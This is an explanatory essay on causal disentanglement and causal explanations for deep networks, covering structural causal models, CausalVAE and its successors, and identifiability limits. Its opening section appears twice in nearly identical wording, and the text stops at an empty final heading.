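# Causal disentanglement and causal explanations as ways to make deep learning more transparent

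## What is causal about a representation or an explanation?

Causal disentanglement and causal explanation both use the mathematics of cause and effect to make deep neural networks easier to understand. In causal disentanglement, researchers train networks whose internal variables are meant to represent real things, such as the position of a lamp in a photograph, and the effects those things have on one another. In causal explanation, they take an existing network, usually an image classifier, and work out how its decision would have changed if something in the input had been different. Advocates of both tend to contrast their work with older methods that they believe capture only correlations.

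A deep network computes its output using a very large number of weights adjusted during training. A single weight usually means nothing to a human reader, so someone can read all of them and still not understand how the network works. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, similarly define a black box as a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe, but whose mapping between the two is unknown or too complicated to follow. They add that opacity depends on the observer. A developer may be able to follow a computation that makes no sense to a doctor.

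*Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) compares two broad remedies. The first is to build a model with readable internal variables from the start. In a model of gene activity, for instance, each internal variable might stand for a biological process, and switching that variable on would raise or lower the activity of the genes involved. The second is to leave the model as it is and explain it after training, which is called post-hoc explanation. Moran and Aragam prefer the first because a post-hoc explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what the model actually computes.

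Afroogh and colleagues go further. They argue that if an explanation matched the model completely, the model would no longer be a black box, so any explanation of a real black box must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This seems too strong to me as a general rule, because a partial explanation can be faithful about what it covers, just as a street map can be right about the streets while leaving out most of the city.

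## What is causal about a representation or an explanation?

Causal disentanglement and causal explanation both use the mathematics of cause and effect to make deep neural networks easier to understand. In causal disentanglement, researchers train networks whose internal variables are meant to represent real things, such as the position of a lamp in a photograph, and the effects those things have on one another. In causal explanation, they take an existing network, usually an image classifier, and work out how its decision would have changed if something in the input had been different. Advocates of both tend to contrast their work with older methods that they think capture only correlations.

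A deep network computes its output using a very large number of learned weights, and a single weight usually means nothing to a person. Someone can therefore inspect every weight and still not understand how the network works. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, similarly define a black box as a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe, but whose mapping between the two is unknown or too complicated to follow. They add that opacity depends on the observer. A developer may be able to follow a computation that makes no sense to a doctor.

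*Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026) compares two broad remedies. One is to build a model with readable internal variables from the start. In a model of gene activity, for instance, each internal variable might stand for a biological process, and switching it on would change the activity of the genes involved. The other is to leave the model as it is and explain it after training, which is called post-hoc explanation. Moran and Aragam note that a post-hoc explanation may not match what the model computes. This match is usually called faithfulness.

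Afroogh and colleagues go further and argue that a model with a completely faithful explanation would no longer be a black box, so any explanation of a real black box must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This seems too strong, since a street map leaves out most of a city and can still be right about the streets. But their argument does mean that whoever offers an explanation has to show that it is right about the part it covers. Whoever builds a readable model also has to show that the variable labelled "lamp" follows the lamp.

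### Structural causal models

Both remedies borrow their vocabulary from the structural causal model (SCM), a formalism associated above all with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An SCM is a set of variables with one assignment for each:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

PAᵢ denotes the "parents" of Xᵢ, the variables that directly cause it. The function fᵢ is deterministic, and the noise term Uᵢ covers everything the model leaves out. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child gives a graph, which must not contain loops. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, also require the noise terms to be independent of one another, because any dependence would point to a common cause missing from the model. The sign := means that the left side is computed from the right, so the formula cannot be reversed like an ordinary equation.

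*CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that later papers reuse. A lamp shines on a swinging pendulum, which casts a shadow. The lamp's position and the pendulum's angle cause the shadow's position and length. Yang and colleagues wrote a simulator that samples the lamp's angle and the pendulum's angle independently, each from about −45 to +45 degrees, calculates the shadow by trigonometry and renders the scene as a small image. They made about 7,000 images this way.

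Some made-up arithmetic in place of the trigonometry shows the kinds of question that an SCM can answer. Let L be the lamp's distance from the centre and A the pendulum's angle, both on a scale where the average is zero, and let the shadow's length be

S := 10 + 2L + A + U

where U stands for, say, bumps in the ground, and also averages zero.

A question about association concerns what one variable indicates about another when nobody interferes. If the shadow has length 18, the lamp is probably well away from the centre, so P(L | S = 18) differs from P(L). Given enough pictures, an ordinary statistical model can learn to predict the lamp's position from the shadow, or the shadow from the lamp's position.

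A question about intervention is about what happens when somebody sets a variable from outside. Pearl writes do(S = 18) for deleting the assignment for S, putting 18 in its place and leaving the other assignments alone. This cuts the shadow off from its usual causes but does not move the lamp, so P(L | do(S = 18)) = P(L). Setting the lamp does affect the shadow, whose average length becomes 10 under do(L = 0). Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this asymmetry with open umbrellas, which suggest that it is raining, although closing them does not stop the rain.

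A counterfactual question concerns one particular picture. If a picture has L = 3, A = 1 and S = 18, for example, how long would its shadow have been if the lamp had stood at 0? *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (Carloni, Berti and Colantonio, 2023) describes Pearl's three-step procedure for answering such questions. The first step infers the noise, here a bump in the ground, from what happened. Since 10 + 6 + 1 = 17 and the shadow is 18, U must be 1. The second step sets L to 0, and the third recomputes the shadow, which gives 10 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 12. This differs from the interventional average of 10 because the picture keeps its own angle and noise.

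Answering each of these questions requires more knowledge than the one before. A causal graph with its probabilities is enough for interventions, but counterfactuals also require the functions and the noise terms. Observational data alone often cannot determine even the graph. For example, stork numbers predict birth rates in Europe reasonably well, but as Schölkopf and colleagues point out, the data fit equally well whether storks bring babies, babies attract storks, or a third factor such as economic development drives both. Choosing between these explanations requires experiments or assumptions.

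A less obvious gap is that do(S = 18) is an operation on formulas and does not specify what a person in the room would have to do to carry it out. Yang and colleagues note that a causal model of the pendulum could produce a picture with a lamp and a pendulum but no shadow. It is not clear what physical action would produce that scene. A second lamp might wash out the shadow, but the scene would then contain two lamps instead of one.

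*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) proves that if an action counts as an intervention on the shadow only when it changes the shadow and leaves everything else as the model predicts, then every model that fits the passive observations passes every experiment. Any action that contradicts the model's predictions simply doesn't count as that intervention. Even a model in which the shadow moves the lamp would pass, if it fitted the pictures. Researchers therefore have to say beforehand which actions count as which interventions. This is fairly easy for a lamp but much harder for photographs of faces, where Yang and colleagues treat smiling as a cause of an open mouth.

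### Autoencoders, disentangled representations and saliency maps

A pendulum picture reaches the computer as 36,864 numbers (96 by 96 pixels in four channels), and none of them is the angle of anything. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of networks that compresses such a picture into a few latent variables and rebuilds it from them. The encoder turns the picture x into a probability distribution q(z | x) over the latent variables z, and the decoder turns a sample of z back into a picture. Training maximises

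E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where the expectation measures how well the decoder rebuilds the picture, and the KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution strays from a fixed prior p(z), usually a set of independent normal variables. Because the prior is known, one can also draw a fresh z from it and decode that into a new picture. *Structure by Architecture* (2020) gives this a causal reading: the decoder runs in the direction of causation, from the factors behind an image to the image, and the encoder runs against it.

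That formula does not require any single latent variable to represent the lamp, so the network may encode the lamp across all of them or mix it with the pendulum. In a disentangled representation, each coordinate corresponds to one latent factor. Much early work pursued this by giving the KL term more weight, which pushes the coordinates towards independence. This makes sense if the factors are independent, but a shadow depends on the lamp that casts it. *Shadow Datasets, New challenging datasets for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) distinguishes disentanglement in the older sense, which assumes mutually independent factors, from causal representation learning, which looks for the causal relations between them. Causal disentanglement still assigns one coordinate to each factor but does not assume the factors are independent. Changing the lamp's coordinate should then change the shadow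 too, but changing the shadow's coordinate should not change the lamp. CausalVAE aims for this by placing a small SCM between encoder and decoder.

A saliency map belongs to the other remedy, explanation after training. It scores every pixel in an image by its importance to a trained classifier's output, usually as a heat map laid over the image. If the output is "lamp on the left", the bright area might cover the lamp or the shadow. Many saliency maps are computed from gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, call this functional relevance and observe that it depends only on the prediction function, not on how the data are distributed. But these maps still explain the output in terms of pixels, and Moran and Aragam remark that a single pixel has no causal content of its own, which is one reason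 to want explanations in terms of lamps and shadows.

### Causes in the world and causes in the model

The lamp moving the shadow is a causal relation in the scene. A classifier also has a causal structure, in which the pixels cause the output through the weights. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) treats the trained model itself as the SCM, with the input features as possible causes and the prediction as the event to explain. This SCM is unusually convenient because anyone with access can change an input, run the network again and look at the result, which is seldom possible with causal systems in the world.

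Causation in a model can run in the opposite direction from causation in the scene it classifies. Suppose a classifier trained to report which side a lamp is on has come to depend on the lamp's shadow. Editing the shadow in the picture flips the answer, so the shadow is a cause of the output. In the scene, the lamp causes the shadow, and changing the shadow would not move the lamp.

Raskutti and colleagues distinguish functional from causal irrelevance. A feature is functionally irrelevant if changing it alone never changes f(x), and causally irrelevant if P(Y | do(Xⱼ = x)) is the same for every value x. If Y is the side the lamp is on, the shadow is functionally relevant because the classifier depends on it, but causally irrelevant because it has no effect on where the lamp is. If the lamp is visible in the picture, the shadow adds no information beyond what the lamp gives, and a good enough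 predictor could do without it.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values has practical consequences. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a prediction among the input features. The interventional version breaks the correlations between features, and the observational version keeps them. In one test, the researchers trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by importance and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with their average values. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more. In another test, they used gene activity from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. The observational version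 also assigned importance to body mass index in a mortality model that did not use it.

Their title does not quite capture the distinction between model and world, however, because correlations in data are not necessarily causal. The observational ranking did well on the genes because the fitted model had selected a few from each correlated group, and observational Shapley values spread the credit to the others. This helps a biologist decide which genes to test next, but establishing causes still requires those tests.

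*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) makes the same point with the example of a customer who is refused credit. Why the system denied the customer credit is a different question from why the customer is not creditworthy. According to the paper, even data scientists experienced in causal inference have trouble distinguishing the two.

The word "causal" means something different in each of the two lines of research. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) distinguishes the generative process in the world from the generative model that represents it. When Yang and colleagues call a representation causal, they claim that their model matches the process, and a mismatch with the actual lamp and shadow would prove them wrong. Calling an explanation of a classifier causal is normally a claim about the classifier, and even a model that recovered the lamp, the pendulum and the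 shadow perfectly would not show which of them a separate classifier uses.

### How causality and explainable AI have met

Causality and explainable AI developed as separate fields. Carloni and colleagues searched four bibliographic databases for peer-reviewed work on both and sorted the 51 publications they kept by how each relates the two. Some criticise explainable AI for its lack of a causal basis. Only three explicitly use explanation methods to help find causes in the world, by suggesting which experiments are worth running. The rest use causality to explain models. Some of these borrow tools such as the do-operator, some hold that access to a system's causal model already explains the system, and others rebuild "counterfactual explanations" on a proper SCM. In explainable AI, that term usually means the smallest change to an input that alters the prediction, which need not involve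 an SCM. Carloni and colleagues think that using causality to explain models is the most promising of the three approaches.

One of the three papers, by Zednik and Boelsen, contrasts a bank with a clinic. If an explanation shows that double the income would have secured the loan, a real rise in income will change the outcome, because the bank's model makes the decision. If an explanation shows that weight loss would lower a patient's predicted risk of diabetes, the patient's actual risk may not change, because the model only approximates the biology. People who complain that explanations "lack causality" often confuse these cases. A network that has learned only correlations still produces its outputs by a causal process, and an account of that process can be correct but useless to the patient.

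The count of three is a poor measure of how much work goes into each approach. The search required a phrase such as "explainable AI" in the title, abstract or keywords, so it probably missed much of the research on building readable models. The abstract of *CausalVAE*, for example, contains no such phrase. On the view that a causal model explains itself, Carloni and colleagues concede that the model's causal claims rest on strong, often untestable assumptions, and that a graph with hundreds of variables would be hard to read.

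## How does CausalVAE learn factors that cause one another?

Yang and colleagues presented CausalVAE at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2021. It has a small structural causal model between its encoder and decoder. Training it requires choosing the concepts beforehand, such as the pendulum's angle, and labeling every picture for each concept. Yang and colleagues call this weak supervision because the model isn't given the causal graph, although the labels are complete. Researchers later developed several models to address CausalVAE's weaknesses.

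### From the picture to the factors and back

The encoder takes a picture x and produces a noise vector ε with one component for each factor. Each component represents what the factor's causes do not explain, such as the bump in the ground under the shadow. Training pushes these components towards independent standard normal distributions.

The causal layer turns the noise into the factors z. It assumes that every factor is a weighted sum of its causes plus its own noise:

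z = Aᵀz + ε

The matrix A holds the causal strengths. Its entry Aⱼᵢ gives the effect of factor j on factor i, and a zero means that the graph has no arrow from j to i. Since z appears on both sides, the layer solves for it:

z = (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ε

Here I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists if the graph has no loops, and multiplying by it adds up direct and indirect effects in one step.

Next comes the mask layer, which computes every factor a second time from its parents:

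zᵢ = gᵢ(Aᵢ ∘ z; ηᵢ) + εᵢ

Aᵢ is the column of A that holds the arrows into factor i. The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so every factor that is not a parent of i becomes zero. The function gᵢ is mildly nonlinear, with learned parameters ηᵢ. A linear function would have matched the causal layer, but Yang and colleagues found training more stable with a nonlinear one. The mask layer gives each factor in z an input side and an output side, which interventions need.

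Finally, the decoder draws the picture from the rebuilt factors. In practice each factor is a short vector instead of a single number, with 4 components in the simulated datasets and 32 for faces.

### An intervention in numbers

Suppose there are only three factors, the pendulum, the light and the shadow, and that training has produced

shadow = 0.8 × pendulum − 0.5 × light + noise

Suppose also that the encoder reads the noises (1, 0.4, 0.1) from a picture. The pendulum and the light have no parents, so they equal their noises, 1 and 0.4. The shadow is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7.

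The intervention do(pendulum = 0) sets the pendulum to 0 on both sides of the mask layer. The layer then recomputes the shadow as 0 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, the light stays at 0.4, and the decoder draws a picture from (0, 0.4, −0.1).

For do(shadow = 0), changing the input side has no effect because the shadow has no children. The mask layer would restore the shadow to 0.7 from its parents, so the output side must also be fixed at 0. The decoder then receives (1, 0.4, 0). Both causes keep their values because A has no arrow from the shadow to either of them.

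Papers on these models usually call this an intervention, but because it keeps the picture's own light and noise, it is strictly a counterfactual.

The arithmetic follows the graph by construction, but training determines whether the decoder draws a pendulum at angle 0 with a matching shadow, and whether the coordinate named "pendulum" represents the pendulum at all.

### What the loss rewards

Training minimises

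L = −ELBO + αH(A) + βlᵤ + γlₘ

where α, β and γ are weights that Yang and colleagues mostly set to 1. ELBO stands for evidence lower bound, the quantity that an ordinary VAE maximises. In CausalVAE it has three parts:

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(ε | x, u) ‖ p(ε)) − KL(q(z | x, u) ‖ p(z | u))

The expectation rewards good reconstruction, as before. The KL term for ε keeps the noise close to independent standard normals. The KL term for z uses a prior that gives each factor zᵢ a normal distribution centred on its own label uᵢ. This term penalizes the model whenever the "pendulum" coordinate strays from the pendulum's labelled angle, which is how each coordinate comes to represent its labelled factor.

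H(A) penalises loops in the graph. With n concepts and a positive constant c, it is

H(A) = tr((I + cA∘A)ⁿ) − n

Squaring the entries of A makes them non-negative, so positive and negative effects cannot cancel, and every loop adds to the diagonal of the matrix power. Without loops, each diagonal entry is 1, the trace is n and H(A) is zero. Because H(A) is smooth, ordinary gradient descent can reduce it, which avoids a slow search through all possible graphs.

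The other two terms fit A to the labels and to the learned factors:

lᵤ = E‖u − σ(Aᵀu)‖²

lₘ = E Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − gᵢ(Aᵢ ∘ z; ηᵢ)‖²

A low lᵤ means that the labels of a concept's parents predict the concept's label well. Here σ is the logistic function, which suits yes-or-no labels. A low lₘ means that the learned factors of a concept's parents predict the concept's learned factor well.

Learning z and A together was difficult, so Yang and colleagues added a pretraining stage. For ten passes through the data, they fitted A to the labels alone, with the rest of the network switched off. The initial graph therefore summarises only the labels, and anyone with those labels could compute it without a neural network.

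### What the experiments found

Besides the pendulum, Yang and colleagues simulated a dataset called Flow, in which a ball raises the water in a cup and water runs out through a hole. The ball's size affects the water's height, and the height and the hole's position affect the flow. They also used two groups of labels from CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 photographs of faces. One group is gender, smiling, open eyes and open mouth, and the other is age, gender, baldness and beard.

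The researchers took training pictures, set one factor to a fixed value and looked at what CausalVAE's decoder produced. When they fixed the pendulum's angle, the pendulum hung at almost the same angle in every picture and the shadow moved to fit. Changing the smile changed the mouth, but changing the mouth did not change the smile. For comparison, they trained ConditionVAE, which receives the labels but has no causal layer. On the Flow dataset, changing the water's height or the flow in that model also changed the ball, which makes no physical sense.

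On Flow, Yang and colleagues report that changing the ball's size also changed the flow of water. This result is harder to explain because, in their graph, the ball's size affects the flow through the water's height, and a single pass through the mask layer carries a change only to a factor's children. For the change to reach the flow, the model would need a second pass, a direct arrow from ball size to flow in the learned A, or a decoder that mixes the factors.

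Yang and colleagues judged these pictures by eye. Li, Sun and Feng (2024), in *Causal Representation Learning via Counterfactual Intervention*, retrained CausalVAE and counted which changes appeared. On Pendulum, all four intended effects appeared, but so did three of the eight that should have been absent. With age, gender, baldness and beard, half of the intended effects and five of the eight unwanted ones appeared. Deleting the false arrows from CausalVAE's graph improved both counts for this group of faces. With the smile labels, however, it lowered the share of intended effects from 100% to 75%, and Pendulum still showed three of the eight unwanted effects. A correct graph is therefore not enough to keep the factors separate in the pictures. Li and colleagues were promoting their own model, which got a perfect score on all four datasets, so their results for CausalVAE deserve some caution.

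### Labels or causal layer?

The main numerical evidence in the CausalVAE paper is the maximal information coefficient (MIC), which measures how much a learned factor and its label reveal about each other. It runs from 0 to 100 here. β-VAE is an older model without labels that pushes its coordinates towards independence, and CausalVAE-unsup is a reduced version of CausalVAE. These are the scores that Yang and colleagues report, with standard errors for the two models that use labels:

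| Dataset | CausalVAE | ConditionVAE | CausalVAE-unsup | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 95.1 ± 2.4 | 93.8 ± 3.3 | 21.2 | 22.6 |
| Flow | 72.1 ± 1.3 | 75.5 ± 2.3 | 22.8 | 23.6 |
| CelebA, smile | 83.7 ± 6.2 | 78.8 ± 10.9 | 27.2 | 22.5 |
| CelebA, beard | 92.3 ± 5.6 | 89.8 ± 6.2 | 11.4 | 22.4 |

Averaged over the four datasets, ConditionVAE scores about 62 points more than β-VAE, and CausalVAE scores about 1 point more than ConditionVAE, so by this measure nearly all of the readability comes from the labels. Yang and colleagues conclude that CausalVAE aligns best with the concepts, but ConditionVAE scores higher on Flow, and CausalVAE's lead on the other three datasets is small compared with the standard errors.

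CausalVAE-unsup lacks both the mask layer and the label-based prior, so it is unclear which omission caused the drop from 95.1 to 21.2 on Pendulum. ConditionVAE's score of 93.8 suggests it was the missing prior. A cleaner test would keep the prior and remove only the mask layer.

Li and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. When they corrected CausalVAE's graph, MIC (measured from 0 to 1) barely changed on three of the four datasets and rose from 0.721 to 0.773 on Flow. When they kept only 10% of the labels, MIC fell from 0.800 to 0.520 on the smile data and from 0.937 to 0.801 on Pendulum.

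It also matters whether the encoder receives the labels, because a network that can copy them will align with them easily. In Yang and colleagues' formulas, the encoder receives both x and the labels u. However, the layer sizes they list for the simulated data leave room only for the pixels, so the experiments may have avoided this problem. *Causal Flow-based Variational Auto-Encoder for Disentangled Causal Representation Learning* (Fan, Kou and Gao, 2023) keeps the labels out of its encoder to prevent this leakage.

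Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023) object in their survey, *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, that MIC does not capture the disentanglement of causal factors. Even a high MIC shows only that the "pendulum" coordinate carries information about the pendulum, not whether it also carries information about other factors. For example, a coordinate could store the pendulum's angle in its first two decimal places and the lamp's angle in the next two. Its MIC with the pendulum label would be close to perfect, although it contains both factors.

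CausalVAE does better on a measure that penalises such mixing. *Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023), by much the same group, reports a disentanglement score that reaches 1 when each coordinate helps to predict only one factor. On Pendulum, CausalVAE scored 0.885 and iVAE, a label-conditioned VAE without a causal layer, scored 0.483. On Flow, the scores were 0.819 and 0.730. This is the best evidence that CausalVAE's design helps beyond what the labels provide, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the causal layer. CausalVAE also ties each coordinate to one label, whereas in iVAE, as the paper defines it, the prior for each coordinate may depend on all the labels. This difference alone could account for much of the gap.

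The causal layer clearly adds a rule for interventions. In ConditionVAE, no equation connects the pendulum's coordinate to the shadow's, so setting one cannot update the other. CausalVAE has such an equation, but its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the causal graph.

### What the theorem proves about the graph

Yang and colleagues also offer a theorem on identifiability, the property that the data and the stated assumptions fix the latent factors up to harmless changes. They need the labels because, without some such extra information or assumption, no method can guarantee disentanglement. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the pictures really come from a model of CausalVAE's form and that the decoder loses no information about the factors. It then takes two such models that generate the same pictures for the same labels and relates their parameters as follows:

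T(f⁻¹(x)) = B₂T̃(f̃⁻¹(x)) + b₂

T(h(x, u)) = B₁T̃(h̃(x, u)) + b₁

Here f is the decoder, h is the encoder, T contains the statistics that describe each factor's distribution, and the tilde marks the other model. B₂ is diagonal, so the factors of the two models correspond one to one, apart from rescaling and shifting. B₁ only has to be invertible, so it may mix the noise terms.

Neither equation contains A. The theorem includes the matrix (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ among the identifiable parameters, but the definition of equivalence places no condition on it, so two models with different graphs can count as equivalent. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues say that their argument determines A only up to a "linear equivalent class". They add that the nonlinear mask layer and the non-Gaussian labels determine which graph in that class is the true one, but they do not prove this. Their proof of the theorem treats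 the mask layer as part of the decoder.

CausalVAE's pretraining stage chooses the loop-free graph that leaves the least unexplained variance in the labels. In a two-label example, the shadow S depends on the pendulum P through S = 0.8P + noise, where P and the noise both have mean zero and variance 1. Pretraining chooses the true arrow, from P to S, because it leaves a total variance of 2 unexplained, 1 from P and 1 from the noise. The reverse arrow leaves 2.25, which is all of S's variance (1.64) plus the part of P's variance that S does not explain (0.61).

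Recording the shadow in metres instead of decimetres divides its values by ten. The true arrow then leaves 1.01 and the reverse arrow leaves 0.63, so the change of unit alone makes the reverse arrow score better. The theorem cannot rule out such a reversal because it fixes each factor only up to rescaling. In CelebA, where the labels are −1 or 1, the two directions score the same for any pair of labels considered alone.

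Yang and colleagues nevertheless report that the learned graph quickly converged to the true one for the smile data and to an almost correct one for the beard data. For faces, "true" means the graph that the researchers drew, in which smiling opens the mouth. Li and colleagues use the same four concepts but describe a graph in which gender, smiling and the mouth all influence the eyes. No experiment on faces has settled which graph is right, so agreement with either is weak evidence that a model has discovered causes.

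In their survey, Komanduri and colleagues also doubt the learned graph. They note that a smooth penalty on loops does not guarantee the right graph, and that the method can recover it only up to a supergraph, which contains the true arrows and possibly others. They add that assuming a linear SCM is often unrealistic. It is unrealistic for the pendulum, for example, because Yang and colleagues' simulator computes the shadow by trigonometry. The mask layer's nonlinear functions relax the assumption somewhat, but the causal layer that first produces z remains linear.

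### Relatives that start from a known graph

Most related models require the user to supply the causal graph instead of learning it. An early example is CausalGAN, which Kocaoglu and colleagues published in 2017. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. A causal model over the labels produces a combination such as "male, bearded", and the generator produces a matching face. CausalGAN has no encoder, so it cannot infer the factors from an existing picture. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, changing the beard with CausalGAN sometimes also changed the gender.

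Shen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning*, introduced DEAR, which combines an encoder with adversarial training. They first prove that training can favor the wrong encoder when a model's prior treats the factors as independent. If the real factors affect one another, a correct encoder produces correlated coordinates, which cannot match that prior, but an encoder that mixes the factors can. Unless the labels carry enough weight in the loss, some encoder that mixes the factors therefore scores better than every correct one, and in practice nobody can calculate how much weight is enough.

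DEAR removes this conflict by using an SCM as the prior. The user supplies at least the causal order of the factors, and training learns the strengths of the arrows. Shen and colleagues prove that, with this prior, the best solution is disentangled if the network has unlimited capacity, the SCM is flexible enough to represent the true causal model, and the loss is averaged over the whole population instead of a finite sample. They also add extra coordinates for everything in the picture that has no label, such as the background of a face.

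The proof about independent priors helps explain ConditionVAE's good scores. A prior centred on the labels inherits any correlations among them, so a model that uses one can avoid the conflict without a causal layer.

DEAR can learn from partly labelled data, and Shen and colleagues report competitive results with only about 100 labelled examples. Li and colleagues could not reproduce that success. In their tests on Pendulum, DEAR's MIC was 0.373 with all the labels and 0.245 with a tenth of them, both far below CausalVAE's. With all the labels, however, DEAR showed none of the unwanted effects on that dataset.

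SCM-VAE (2022) keeps CausalVAE's general approach but takes the graph as given and replaces the linear layer with nonlinear functions. Its prior for each factor depends on the factor's own label and those of its parents. In Komanduri and colleagues' tests, SCM-VAE scored 0.764 for disentanglement on Pendulum, below CausalVAE's 0.885, and was slightly ahead on Flow, so supplying the true graph did not reliably help.

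ICM-VAE, the model that Komanduri and colleagues were testing there, also takes the graph as given. It computes each factor as

zᵢ = exp(aᵢ) × εᵢ + bᵢ

where neural networks calculate aᵢ and bᵢ from the factor's parents. The causes can thus change how strongly the noise acts as well as shift the result, and one can always work backwards from zᵢ to εᵢ. Komanduri and colleagues argue that matching the factors is not enough, because two models may agree on the factors and disagree on how each depends on its parents. Their theorem covers these dependencies too, with the graph supplied. ICM-VAE scored 0.997 on Pendulum and 0.988 on Flow.

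Fan and colleagues use almost the same formula in DCVAE, except that the networks also take the picture as input. They describe the model as free of pre-existing SCMs, but it still requires the graph. They declined to compare it with CausalVAE, partly because CausalVAE's mask layer makes it impossible to vary one factor in the picture while keeping the others fixed. They also object that CausalVAE has coordinates only for the labelled concepts, although a face contains many more than four.

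The researchers' other comparisons are informative because they gave the older models the same labels. They trained small classifiers on the learned factors, using 100 examples. On Pendulum, DCVAE reached 99.0% accuracy, an ordinary VAE 98.3% and DEAR 88.0%. On a harder task, predicting attractiveness labels in CelebA, DCVAE reached 81.0%, the best non-causal model 75.3% and DEAR 61.0%. A causal design can help with such tasks, but it doesn't guarantee higher accuracy.

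### Successors since 2025

Recent models keep the basic idea but change other parts. CIDiffuser (2025) generates its counterfactual images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. *FlexCausal* (Jin, Tao and Zhai, 2026) takes the graph as given and drops the assumption that each factor's noise is Gaussian. It uses a separate network to learn the shape of that noise, which may have two peaks, for example.

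FlexCausal also has a loss term that checks the generated picture. During training, the model changes one factor, updates its descendants and generates a new picture. The encoder then processes that picture, and the loss rises if the changed factor lacks its new value, if the descendants do not follow the equations, or if anything else has changed. This addresses the kind of leak that Li and colleagues counted in CausalVAE. But the check relies on the model's own encoder, so an encoder and decoder that share a mistake can still pass it.

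*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (2026) returns to learning the graph. A world model predicts how the state of an environment will change, for instance after a robot moves an object. The plug-in takes the world model's internal state as input instead of a picture, passes it through a causal layer with a learned matrix A, and sends the result to the part that predicts the next state. During training, it aligns its factors with the true state of the environment where that is available, but it doesn't need the true state once trained.

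## When can latent causal factors be recovered at all?

CausalVAE needs a label for every factor in every training picture. Such labels are expensive, and for something like the internal state of a cell, people may not know what to label. It would be easier to give a network only the pictures and let it find the lamp and the pendulum by itself, but a network can reproduce every picture perfectly and still have the wrong factors.

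Moran and Aragam trace this to a difference between two tasks. To generate realistic pictures, a model only has to match the distribution of real pictures, p(x). To interpret the model, we also need the right factors z and the right decoder f, and many combinations of z and f produce the same p(x). Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. A well-trained VAE may have the right p(x), but this is generally no reason to trust what it has learned about the factors.

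### Rotated factors

Suppose that a scene has two independent factors, the pendulum's angle z₁ and the lamp's position z₂, and that each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two other variables:

w₁ = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂

w₂ = −0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂

This rotates the plane of the two factors by about 53 degrees. Each new variable has variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and their covariance is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Because the new variables are jointly normal, zero covariance implies independence, so (w₁, w₂) has the same distribution as (z₁, z₂).

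A picture with z = (1, 2) has w = (2.2, 0.4). Any decoder that works with z will also work with w if it starts by undoing the rotation:

z₁ = 0.6w₁ − 0.8w₂

z₂ = 0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂

This gives (1, 2) again, and the decoder draws the same picture. The prior cannot separate the two codes either, because the density of independent standard normals depends only on the sum of squares, which is 5 for both. But raising w₁ by 1 moves the pendulum by 0.6 and the lamp by 0.8, so w₁ represents neither.

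Statisticians have long known this problem from factor analysis, where the decoder is linear. Moran and Aragam explain that statisticians can solve it there by restricting the model. They may assume, for example, that the independent factors are not normally distributed, or that each factor has at least two "anchor" features, which depend on that factor alone. A neural decoder is more flexible and can undo far more complex transformations of the factors than a rotation.

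### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general version of the argument. Take two or more independent factors with any density p(z) = ∏ p(zᵢ). There are then infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, although

∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for all i and j.

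Every new coordinate depends on every old one. The same approach works for factors that aren't normally distributed. If they are uniformly distributed, for example, one can replace each value with the normal value at the same percentile, rotate as before, and convert the results back to uniform values.

A method that uses only images therefore cannot determine whether z or f(z) generated them. If its coordinates match one set of factors, they mix together the factors in the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not help, because both sets produce the same data.

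The theorem concerns arbitrary data, but real pictures may have structure that favours the right factors, and a network's design may suit that structure. Locatello and colleagues therefore also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify those models without labels.

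There is a further ambiguity when factors cause one another. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, point out that a model can always use the noise terms as its factors. In the earlier example, the shadow's length S was 10 + 2L + A + U, where U stood for bumps in the ground. A decoder given L, A and U can compute S and draw the same pictures as one given L, A and S, even though the graph over L, A and U has no arrows.

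### Why changing one factor helps

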